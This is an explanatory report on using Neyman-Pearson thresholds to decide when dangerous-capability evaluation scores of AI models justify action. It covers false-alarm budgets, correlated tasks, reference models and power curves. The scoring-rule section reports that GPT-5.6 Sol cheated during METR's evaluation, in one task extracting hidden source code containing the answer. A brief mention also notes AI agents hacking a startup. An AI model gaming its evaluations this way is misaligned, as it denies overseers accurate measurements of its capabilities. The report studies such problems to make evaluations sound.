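# Neyman-Pearson Thresholds for Acting on Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

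## What is a Neyman-Pearson threshold, and why use one for dangerous capabilities?

A Neyman-Pearson threshold is a cutoff on a test result. The tester first decides how often the test may raise a false alarm, then picks the test that catches the most real cases within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the method in 1933. It is a standard tool in radar, where an operator has to decide how strong an echo must be to count as an aircraft.

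AI developers face the same kind of decision. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen, and they need to know what score is bad enough to justify a pause or stricter release rules. No published safety framework appears to state the whole Neyman-Pearson rule for this purpose, though its parts exist in separate papers. Any calculation below that applies the theory to an AI evaluation without naming a source is original to this report, and no developer has endorsed it.

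### What the evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. In automated evaluations, the model attempts a set of tasks and a program counts the successes. Other evaluations need human participants. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The evaluators then measure how much access raises the success rate.

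That difference is uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts additional harm against a baseline without any generative AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead compares the model with whatever the actor already has, which by now could include last year's models. The choice of baseline matters because the same model might show large uplift on the first and little on the second. CSIS also points out that an impressive skill can leave an actor about as far from causing harm as before. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges needed to do it.

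A capability threshold is the level of real capability at which a safety framework requires action. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), such thresholds help determine when a developer needs more safeguards and when it should pause or restrict its work. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that the company's Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's explanation describes a capability, not a score: with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

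A cutoff, by contrast, is the score at or above which a test raises an alarm. Google distinguishes the two. Its "critical capability levels" describe what a model can do, while its "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert judgement, are meant to go off before a model reaches such a level unnoticed. Other writers combine the two. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), for example, say in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a capability threshold may itself be a test score. This is convenient, but it can mislead because test scores measure capability imperfectly.

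### Why the same model gets different scores

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month the Institute reported that a newer version of the model had done so in 6 of 10.

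The counts of 3 and 6 successes are not enough on their own to show whether the capability doubled. If the two versions were equally able, and chance alone decided which of the twenty attempts held the nine successes, the newer version would still get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The Institute had other grounds for seeing progress, since the newer version also solved a second simulation that no model had solved before.

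Scores on larger tests vary less, but they still change from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One open model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% in one set-up, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes a model always pick its most likely next word, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still introduce small differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and end up trying different solutions.

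An average can hide how much results vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the agent succeeded at least once in five runs on 24 tasks, but succeeded every time on only 12 of them. Anyone who ran the test once would have recorded the agent as able to do some of the other 12 tasks and unable to do the rest.

The noise is not always this bad. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 computer-use tasks. With the standard interface, the model succeeded at 42 tasks in every run, failed six in every run, and had mixed results on two. Evaluators should therefore measure the noise for each model and each test. I suspect such consistent results are less relevant to safety, because a model close to a capability threshold will tend to face tasks at the edge of its ability, where results vary between runs.

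Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, this means that the score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity, and that one model's score can vary between samples by more than the reported gap between two models. Manufacturers have dealt with this problem for longer. A factory approves a production process if its measured quality index reaches a required value. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) explains that the measured index varies from sample to sample, so approval depends partly on luck. The same is true when an AI model's score is compared with a fixed number, so someone has to decide how much risk of a chance error to accept in each direction.

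This kind of decision rule accounts only for chance variation in test results. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the Institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A thousand more attempts on the same network would not answer that question.

### The running example and its two errors

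Suppose a developer gives a model 100 independent attempts at a hacking task. Experts have agreed beforehand that a true success rate of 10% is acceptable and that 20% is worrying. The true success rate is the share of attempts the model would complete if the test went on forever. The developer observes only the number of successes in 100 attempts, not the true rate.

Independence matters here. Twenty attempts at each of five puzzles would also make 100, but they would provide less information, because a model that can't solve a puzzle tends to fail it repeatedly. According to *evalci*, a margin of error that accounts for this repetition can be more than three times the one evaluators usually report.

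The null hypothesis is the claim that the test presumes true until the score speaks strongly against it, in this case that the model succeeds 10% of the time. The alternative hypothesis is that it succeeds 20% of the time. A test that presumes the model acceptable in this way is an alarm test, and it can go wrong in two ways:

- It can raise an alarm on an acceptable model. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate, which statisticians write as alpha.
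- It can stay silent on a dangerous one. Detection power is the probability that the test does raise an alarm on a model with a stated dangerous level of capability, so a test with 80% power misses one such model in five. If the developer then declares the missed model acceptable, the result is a false clearance.

A test's power depends on how dangerous the model is. The same test has more power against a model that succeeds 40% of the time than against one that succeeds 20%, so a power figure means very little without the level of danger it applies to.

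Now for the scores. A model with a true rate of 10% will land between 5 and 16 successes about 95% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 20% between 13 and 28. The ranges overlap, and a score of 15 would surprise nobody in either case. Two cutoffs suggest themselves, and both are poor:

| Cutoff | False-alarm rate (true rate 10%) | Detection power (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 successes, the first score above the acceptable rate | 42% | 99% |
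| 20 successes, the worrying rate itself | 0.2% | 54% |

The second row shows what happens when a developer uses the capability threshold directly as the cutoff. If the developer worries about models that succeed 20% of the time and acts only when a model succeeds on at least 20 of 100 attempts, it misses 46% of models with a true success rate of exactly 20%.

### What Neyman and Pearson proposed

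Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, answered questions of this form by fixing the probability of the first error and then looking for the test that makes the second as rare as possible. They called the result a "rule of behaviour". Someone who follows it will, in the long run, reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, but the rule does not tell them whether they are right in a particular case. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It lends itself to a different use, in which a smaller value counts as stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, however, a score just over the cutoff and a score far over it lead to the same action with the same guarantee.

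A developer with a single model has good reason to care about that model rather than about long-run error rates, but random noise affects measures of evidence too. *Using evidence to make decisions* (Jenkins, 2020) simulated one physics measurement 1,000 times and computed each time how strongly the data favoured one explanation over another. The results covered the whole conventional scale, from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "decisive", although only the random noise changed between runs. Anyone who intends to act on "decisive" evidence therefore still needs to know how often such evidence arises by chance, which is an error rate.

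### Why someone would fix the false-alarm rate first

Neyman and Pearson did not say which error is worse and left the investigator to balance the two. They cited Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, and noted that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. A regulator who fears a missed danger more than a needless pause could reverse the test by presuming the model dangerous. The reasons for controlling false alarms first are more practical.

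Stopping training disrupts a lot of work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that until the training runs met the stricter requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads". The pause followed a real breach of another company's systems and real doubts about Astra, but it indicates how much a false alarm would disrupt. Gekker and colleagues add a less obvious harm: an evaluation that is too strict may lose people's trust by the time a real danger appears. If alarms go off for harmless models every few months, staff will learn to explain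 them away.

A developer can also publish the number of attempts, the false-alarm rate and the resulting cutoff before the test starts, so that outsiders can check afterwards whether it kept to them. Gekker and colleagues want capability thresholds settled while an evaluation is being designed, before the results are in. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to cutoffs, because after a bad score, people with a launch date to meet will have a strong incentive to conclude that the test was flawed. The false-alarm rate depends only on how acceptable models behave, so developers can estimate it using earlier releases that they judged safe enough. This is useful because a model at the dangerous level may not exist yet.

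Finally, the calculation doesn't need a prior probability of danger, which is an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model is to be dangerous. Developers and their critics may disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred and still agree on how often a 10% model reaches a given score. In some problems, a single test is the best one against every alternative under consideration. Neyman and Pearson noted that in those problems, even knowing exactly how probable each alternative is would not improve the test.

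In exchange, the developer gives up knowing how likely it is that a model that sets off the alarm is dangerous, which is what most people will ask. That probability does depend on the prior, and Jenkins gives the formula. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. If half of the models tested are dangerous, an alarm is right 94% of the time. If there is one dangerous model for every ten acceptable ones, an alarm is right 62% of the time. The false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases.

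## How is the cutoff computed for a fixed false-alarm rate?

To compute a cutoff, a developer needs to know the false-alarm rate it will tolerate and how much an acceptable model's scores vary by chance. In the running example, an acceptable model has a 10% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts. If the developer tolerates a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, the cutoff is 16 successes, which gives a rate of about 4.0%. A cutoff of 15 would give about 7.3%.

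The arithmetic is short. The assumptions behind it are harder to satisfy, and small departures from them can double the false-alarm rate.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

A test could, for example, count the successes in the 100 results, look for a long unbroken run of them, or give more weight to later attempts. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows which test has the most detection power for a given false-alarm rate.

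The likelihood ratio is f1 divided by f0, where f0 is the probability of a particular set of results if the null hypothesis is true (here, a 10% success rate) and f1 is its probability if the alternative is true (20%). A test can use this ratio by raising an alarm when it is above some constant η, raising none when it is below η, and raising one with a fixed probability when it equals η. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if such a test has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, no test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has more detection power.

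The statement of the lemma in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) includes two further claims. First, for every α between 0 and 1, some constant and some coin give exactly that false-alarm rate. Second, any equally powerful test must make the same decisions, except where the ratio equals η or the results have zero probability.

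The false-alarm rate may not exceed α. Adding a result to the set that triggers action raises the false-alarm rate by the probability that an acceptable model produces that result, and raises the detection rate by the probability that a dangerous model does. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so the results with the highest ratios should be added first.

The proof is short. Let φ\*(y) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm on results y, and φ(y) the same probability for any rival test with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Then for every y:

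(φ\*(y) − φ(y)) × (f1(y) − η·f0(y)) ≥ 0

If the second bracket is positive, the likelihood-ratio test always raises an alarm, so φ\*(y) is 1 and no rival can exceed it. If the second bracket is negative, φ\*(y) is 0 and no rival can go below it. In both cases the product can't be negative, and if the second bracket is zero the product is zero. Adding up over all possible results gives:

(power of φ\* − power of φ) − η × (α − false-alarm rate of φ) ≥ 0

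The rival test's false-alarm rate is at most α, and η is not negative, so the rival test can't have more power than the likelihood-ratio test.

### Why the test reduces to counting successes

When attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.2/0.1 = 2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. With k successes in 100 attempts, the ratio is 2^k × (8/9)^(100−k). This depends only on k, and turning one failure into a success multiplies it by 2.25. The ratio therefore rises with the count, so raising an alarm when the ratio is above η is the same as raising an alarm when the count is above some number. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to test AI systems with a mix of AI and human graders, derives this for any pair of success rates.

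The cutoff then follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count:

| Successes | Probability at a true rate of 10% | Probability at a true rate of 20% | Likelihood ratio | False-alarm rate if the alarm starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0.65 | 12.4% |
| 15 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 16 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 3.3 | 4.0% |
| 17 | 1.1% | 7.9% | 7.4 | 2.1% |
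| 18 | 0.5% | 9.1% | 16.8 | 1.0% |

The last column gives the probability of each score or higher at a true rate of 10%, and 16 is the lowest score for which this is below 5%. A cutoff of 16 has about 87% power against a model with a true rate of 20%, though that rate is not used to calculate the last column.

A score of 15 doesn't raise an alarm, even though it is more probable for a worrying model than for an acceptable one, because the cutoff comes from the false-alarm budget and not from the balance of evidence. A developer that picks 5% out of habit still implicitly accepts some trade-off between false alarms and misses. Efendi and colleagues also derive the rule for someone who knows the prior probabilities and wants to minimise expected loss, who would likewise compare the likelihood ratio with a constant. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, that person would choose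 a cutoff of 16 only if a false alarm were between 1.5 and 3.3 times as bad as a miss. If an acceptable model were ten times as probable as a worrying one, the same cutoff would imply that a miss is roughly three to seven times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why the rate is 4.0% and not 5%

The number of successes must be a whole number, so the false-alarm rate jumps from 7.3% with a cutoff of 15 to 4.0% with a cutoff of 16. The developer can use the lemma's weighted coin to reach exactly 5%. The developer would always raise an alarm at 16 or more successes and would raise one at exactly 15 with probability (5.0 − 4.0)/3.3, or about 31%. As Efendi and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to choosing at random between two fixed cutoffs, 15 with a probability of 31% and 16 otherwise.

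Randomizing at a score of 15 gains about 1.5 percentage points of power, but two models that both score 15 could then be treated differently because of a random number. That would be hard to explain to a regulator or to the staff whose project was stopped. Using a cutoff of 16 and reporting the false-alarm rate as 4.0% is simpler. A developer who wants a rate closer to 5% can instead change the number of attempts in advance. With 94 attempts, a cutoff of 15 gives a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, and with 95 attempts the rate goes just over 5%.

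### What happens when the tasks are related

So far every attempt has been independent. Suppose instead that the model tries each of 100 tasks once, and that the tasks come in ten families of ten. One family might be ten web servers with similar flaws. A model that can exploit one of them will probably do better than average on the other nine.

The intra-family correlation measures how closely results within a family move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Statisticians use it to compute a design effect, which is the factor by which the grouping increases the variance of the total score:

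design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per family and ρ is the correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety benchmarks. With ten tasks per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 tasks carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. With 25 tasks per family and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4.

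A design effect of 1.9 increases the standard deviation of an acceptable model's score from 3.0 to 4.1 successes. With a cutoff of 16, a normal approximation then puts the false-alarm rate at about 9%, more than double the calculated 4.0%. Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, drawn at random around the overall average. That model gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. The developer would have to raise the cutoff to 18 to get the rate back below 5%, and this would reduce detection power.

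Stronger correlation makes this worse. If all ten tasks in a family always succeeded or failed together, the score could only be a multiple of 10. An alarm at 16 would go off whenever the model solved at least two families, which an acceptable model would do 26% of the time. Miller describes the standard correction as a sliding scale with this case at one end, where each family counts as a single observation.

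The developer also has to estimate the correlation, and ten families provide little data for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a similar problem in which several texts come from the same person. Margins of error were accurate only after two corrections. One was for the smaller effective sample, and the other was for the small number of groups, because having few groups makes the variance estimate unreliable. With ten groups, the second correction typically places a 5% cutoff 1.83 estimated standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.64.

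Whether the correction for task families is needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between tasks from variation between repeated runs of one task. If the claim concerns only these 100 tasks, the differences between them are fixed, and only run-to-run noise matters. The false-alarm rate is then at most 4.0%, provided the runs are independent. If the claim is about hacking ability in general, the tasks are a sample from a much larger set, and their grouping into families matters. Running each task more often reduces run-to-run noise but can't make up for having too few families. Safety frameworks usually describe a capability rather than a task list, so I think the broader claim is normally the relevant one, and the correction is needed.

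### What counts as one attempt

Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way to misapply this kind of calculation in the evaluator's favour.

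Published results don't always make clear whether a rate counts prompts or responses. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Four out of 328 is a reasonable estimate of the share of prompts that can lead to a harmful response, but users receive individual responses, and the model card didn't give enough information to calculate how many of the 1,640 were harmful. A cutoff for one of these rates would be meaningless for the other.

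### Why the scoring rule must come first

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success. This was a problem in June when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

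The result depended on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

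The estimate of 71 hours lies outside the first interval because that interval covers only chance variation under one scoring rule. A Neyman-Pearson cutoff also accounts only for this variation. Suppose a model in the running example succeeds honestly 11 times, cheats successfully six times and fails 83 times. Counting cheating as failure gives a score of 11 and no alarm, while counting it as success gives 17 and an alarm. If the developer discards the six attempts, the score is 11 out of 94, which is below the corresponding cutoff of 15. A developer that sees these numbers before choosing a rule can choose whether there is an alarm, so the false-alarm rate of 4.0% no longer applies to its procedure.

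Choosing the rule in advance solves only part of the problem. METR already had a standard rule and still didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. The right rule may also depend on the capability being tested. Exploiting a flaw in the test environment is poor evidence of programming ability but might be quite good evidence of hacking ability.

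The same issue arises in scoring runs that finish without a genuine attempt at the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that ran the wrong specialist model. Its analysis therefore first checks whether a run beat a trivial score by a set margin, then measures how well the genuine attempts did. A safety evaluator needs a similar rule for crashes and refusals, since counting them all as failures could make a capable model look weak.

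Grading mistakes can also raise the false-alarm rate. Ham and colleagues cite research in which AI judges of computer code changed their verdicts because of variable names or misleading comments. Suppose an automated grader recognises every real success but also passes 3% of failures. A model with a true success rate of 10% will then appear to succeed 12.7% of the time, and the false-alarm rate at a cutoff of 16 will rise from 4.0% to about 20%. The experts who decide that 10% is acceptable must therefore assume the same grader and scoring rule that the test uses.

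### Two meanings of a 5% false-alarm rate

The 4.0% in the running example describes repeated tests of one model. If a model's true success rate is exactly 10% and the developer runs the whole evaluation many times, about 4% of the runs will raise an alarm. A company's management may instead want to know how many of its acceptable models will raise an alarm.

These rates can be very different. If every acceptable model has a true success rate of 10% or less, each has at most a 4.0% chance of raising an alarm, and the calculated rate is an upper limit for both. But a model might succeed at 18% of the hacking tasks and still be acceptable, perhaps because the tasks are too artificial to matter, and it would set off the alarm about three-quarters of the time. More attempts would reduce the noise in the score but not the differences between acceptable models, so this model would be even less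 likely to score below the cutoff.

To control the false-alarm rate across models, the developer needs data on other models. Developers already compare models in what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. For example, a developer might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model it previously considered safe enough to release. Estimating a false-alarm rate this way requires more than one reference model.

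### How many reference models are enough?

Choosing a cutoff that no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable reference models exceed does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate below 5%. The sample is random, and one with unusually low scores leads to a cutoff that is too low. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless cases, and chose a cutoff this way for each. Only about half of the cutoffs had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

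Their solution uses order statistics, which are simply the scores sorted from lowest to highest. The developer raises an alarm when a new model scores above the k-th lowest of n reference scores. Tong and colleagues prove that the probability that this rule's true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most:

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution.

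The simplest and strictest rule raises an alarm only if a new model scores higher than every reference model. Its false-alarm rate exceeds 5% if none of the reference models comes from the highest-scoring 5% of acceptable models, because the highest reference score is then too low. Each reference model has a 95% chance of falling outside that top group, so all n of them do with probability 0.95^n. With ten reference models this probability is 60%, so the developer can be only 40% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 reference models. Lowering the cutoff to the second-highest reference score would catch more of the dangerous models, but would require 93 reference models for the same confidence.

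| Reference models | Confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 19 | 62% | 15% |
| 30 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5.0% |

A developer could settle for a weaker guarantee, one that limits the false-alarm rate only on average over the sets of reference models it might have had. If the new model comes from the same population as the references, it is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The probability that it scores above all n references is therefore 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 references. With the particular 19 the developer has, the true rate could easily be 10%.

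Assuming a distribution for the scores can also reduce the sample size needed. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the smaller group, too few for the order-statistic method. They remove the minimum sample size by assuming that the data follow normal distributions. An AI developer with ten reference models could similarly assume that scores are normally distributed and set the cutoff 2.91 sample standard deviations above the mean. This gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, if the assumption is true. However, the assumption matters most for unusually high scores, and ten models provide almost no data on those.

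### Do related models count as independent?

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the reference models are independent draws from the same population as the model under test. Tong, Feng and Li name this as a limitation of their method, and it is a serious one for AI models.

Developers often release several sizes and versions of a model with much the same training data and methods. Sixty reference models might consist of ten versions each of six underlying models. If versions of the same model always had the same score, there would be only six independent scores, and confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% would fall from 95% to 26%. The real figure would lie in between, depending on how much the versions differ. Saved copies from different points in one training run probably add very little independent information. Models from different companies add more, but those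 companies use overlapping data and copy each other's techniques.

A second problem is that a new flagship model is usually better than its predecessors, so it isn't a draw from the same population. It may beat all 59 reference models simply because it is newer. An alarm based on older models would then go off for almost every new flagship, whether or not it is dangerous. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, relative assessments can usually clear models that are behind the frontier, but a model that improves on every reference may need further tests, depending on how close it might be to a capability threshold.

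If a developer considers its earlier models acceptable partly because they scored low on this same test, acceptable models with high scores will be missing from the reference set. This selection effect makes the cutoff too low, so the developer will get more false alarms than it expects. To avoid this, it needs some other reason to think the reference models are acceptable, such as a long period of public use without serious harm. Kaur considers the rate at which a test flags acceptable models particularly hard to estimate, and suggests using an upper bound where an estimate isn't possible.

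Few developers are likely to have 59 suitable reference models. Most could still use the cutoff of 16, which needs none, but they could then claim only that a model with a true success rate of 10% or less would rarely set off the alarm. Whether 10% is the right dividing line is a question for experts on the threat rather than a statistical one. Repeated testing also needs separate treatment, because the 4.0% chance of a false alarm applies to each test, and a developer may run dozens.

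## How much detection power remains when the strength of uplift is unknown?

With 100 attempts, the cutoff of 16 catches 87% of models whose true success rate is 20%. But no developer knows in advance how capable a dangerous model will be. It might succeed 15% of the time, or 40%. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it names one value and composite if it covers a range, and "this model is dangerous" is almost always composite. A full description of the test's power is therefore a curve:

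| True success rate | Probability of an alarm (16 or more successes) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% (the false-alarm rate) |
| 12% | 14% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 18% | 74% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 25% | 99% |
| 30% | over 99.9% |

The model in this example works alone, so the table shows success rates instead of uplift. A trial that compares people with and without access to a model has the same kind of curve, but its table would list uplift in the left-hand column.

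Aircraft engineers already report inspections this way. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) describes the probability of detecting a crack as a function of its length. The usual summary is the crack length that inspectors detect 90% of the time, with an upper confidence bound because the curve is an estimate. In one set of bolt-hole inspections, that length was 0.033 and its upper bound was 0.042. The hacking test reaches 90% detection at a true success rate between 20% and 21%.

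The engineers can fit the curve to signals from real cracks of known length, and the military handbook that Xia and colleagues follow recommends using at least 40 such cracks. Few AI developers have reference models with known, dangerous levels of capability, so the table above comes from the binomial formula instead, which assumes independent attempts.

Xia and colleagues also warn that the detection rates of two inspection methods are comparable only if their false-alarm rates are equal. For example, lowering the hacking cutoff to 15 raises the power from 43% to 54% when the true rate is 15%, but only by allowing more false alarms, so the lower cutoff isn't a better test.

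### Why one cutoff is best against every strength

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test against one specific alternative, such as 20%. In the running example, the same test is also best against other alternatives.

If the dangerous success rate is 20%, turning one failure into a success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.25. For any other dangerous rate p, the factor is (p/0.1) × (0.9/(1 − p)), which is 1.6 if p is 15% and 6 if p is 40%. The factor is above 1 for every p above 10%, so the likelihood ratio rises with the number of successes. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood ratio. The best test for every such p is therefore a cutoff on the number of successes. The cutoff is always 16 because it depends only on the false-alarm rate.

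The general result is the Karlin-Rubin theorem. If a single number describes the strength of the danger and the likelihood ratio is monotone, a simple cutoff is "uniformly most powerful", meaning that no test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has more power against any strength of danger. The theorem also covers a range of acceptable models, because a model with a true rate below 10% triggers a false alarm even less often than one at 10%.

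Experts who disagree about whether danger starts at 15% or 40% can thus agree on the test. They will still disagree about whether it is good enough, since it catches 43% of models with a 15% rate and practically all of those with a 40% rate. The developer can choose the cutoff without knowing the strength of the uplift, but needs to know it to say how often the test will catch a dangerous model.

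### The weakest uplift worth detecting

To judge whether a power curve is good enough, the developer has to name the smallest uplift of concern, the weakest uplift that would justify action. It can then compare this with the minimum detectable uplift, the weakest uplift that the study detects with a stated power, usually 80%. In the running example, the test reaches 80% power at a true rate of just under 19%, about nine percentage points above the acceptable rate. By this standard, 100 attempts are enough if experts would want to act at 20%, but the developer needs about 270 if they would want to act at 15%.

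*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning uplift studies in this order, starting from the "smallest effect size of safety concern". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues ask for at least 95% power at a 5% false-alarm rate because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. The hacking test would need about 140 attempts to meet that standard at a true rate of 20%.

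Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement in performance as their example of a smallest effect. A ratio alone doesn't determine how large a study has to be. Success rates that rise from 10% to 50% and from 1% to 5% are both fivefold improvements, but the second takes about fifteen times as many participants to detect with the same power. The first also adds 40 successes per 100 people, compared with 4 for the second. A developer that names a ratio should therefore also state the baseline it expects. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a baseline of zero as a special case, in which the ratio is infinite and the model deserves the highest level of scrutiny. However, a small control group can score zero by chance. If 5% of unaided people can do a task, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a group of 20 will succeed.

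The minimum detectable uplift depends on the study's design, so researchers can calculate it before they collect data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as the power calculation in reverse and cites a worked example by Miller, in which sampling more responses per question, with the same model and questions, reduced the minimum detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

One study can have very different minimum detectable effects for different questions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other, reports them all. Its overall estimate for each capability, which pools most of the data, can detect effects of two to three percentage points. For a single pair of models in a single setting, it couldn't detect any effect below 40 points with 80% power, partly because each such comparison has little data and partly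 because the study divides its allowed false-alarm rate among 216 of them. Someone who read only the overall figure might trust a reassuring result from one comparison far more than they should.

Researchers should derive the smallest uplift of concern from an analysis of the threat before the study starts. Otherwise they may be tempted to set it at whatever level their study could detect, and by that method every study would have adequate power.

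### When danger can take more than one form

The Karlin-Rubin theorem applies only when a single number orders models from harmless to dangerous, but many evaluations produce several numbers. Suppose a developer measures ten skills and expresses each score in standard errors, so that an acceptable model averages 0 on every skill and chance moves each score up or down by about 1. The noise is normally distributed and independent between skills.

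The developer could add up the ten scores and raise an alarm if the total exceeds 5.2, or it could look only at the highest score and raise an alarm if that exceeds 2.57. Both tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their power depends on what kind of dangerous model turns up:

| Test | One skill rises by 3 | All ten skills rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 24% | 94% |
| Highest score | 68% | 45% |

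When one skill rises by 3, the total also rises by 3, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 and mostly hides the rise. When all ten skills rise by 1, the total rises by 10, which is easy to detect. The highest score is better at detecting one large rise than many small ones. Its cutoff has to be high, at 2.57, because any of the ten skills can cause a false alarm, and a skill that has risen by 1 exceeds that cutoff only about 6% of the time.

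Here, ignorance about the danger does affect the choice of test, because no test is best in both cases. By the lemma, the most powerful test uses the sum of the scores if all ten skills rise by the same amount, but only one skill's score if that skill alone rises and is known in advance. The single-skill test would have 91% power. Not knowing which skill to watch reduces this to 68%.

The gap widens as the number of measurements grows. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the highest score with the sum of squared scores, which is similar to the plain sum but also counts unusually low scores. When one of p measurements has shifted, the sum of squares can detect the shift only if it is at least about p^(1/4) standard errors, while the highest score needs only about √(2 ln p). For 10,000 measurements, that is roughly 10 standard errors against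 4.3.

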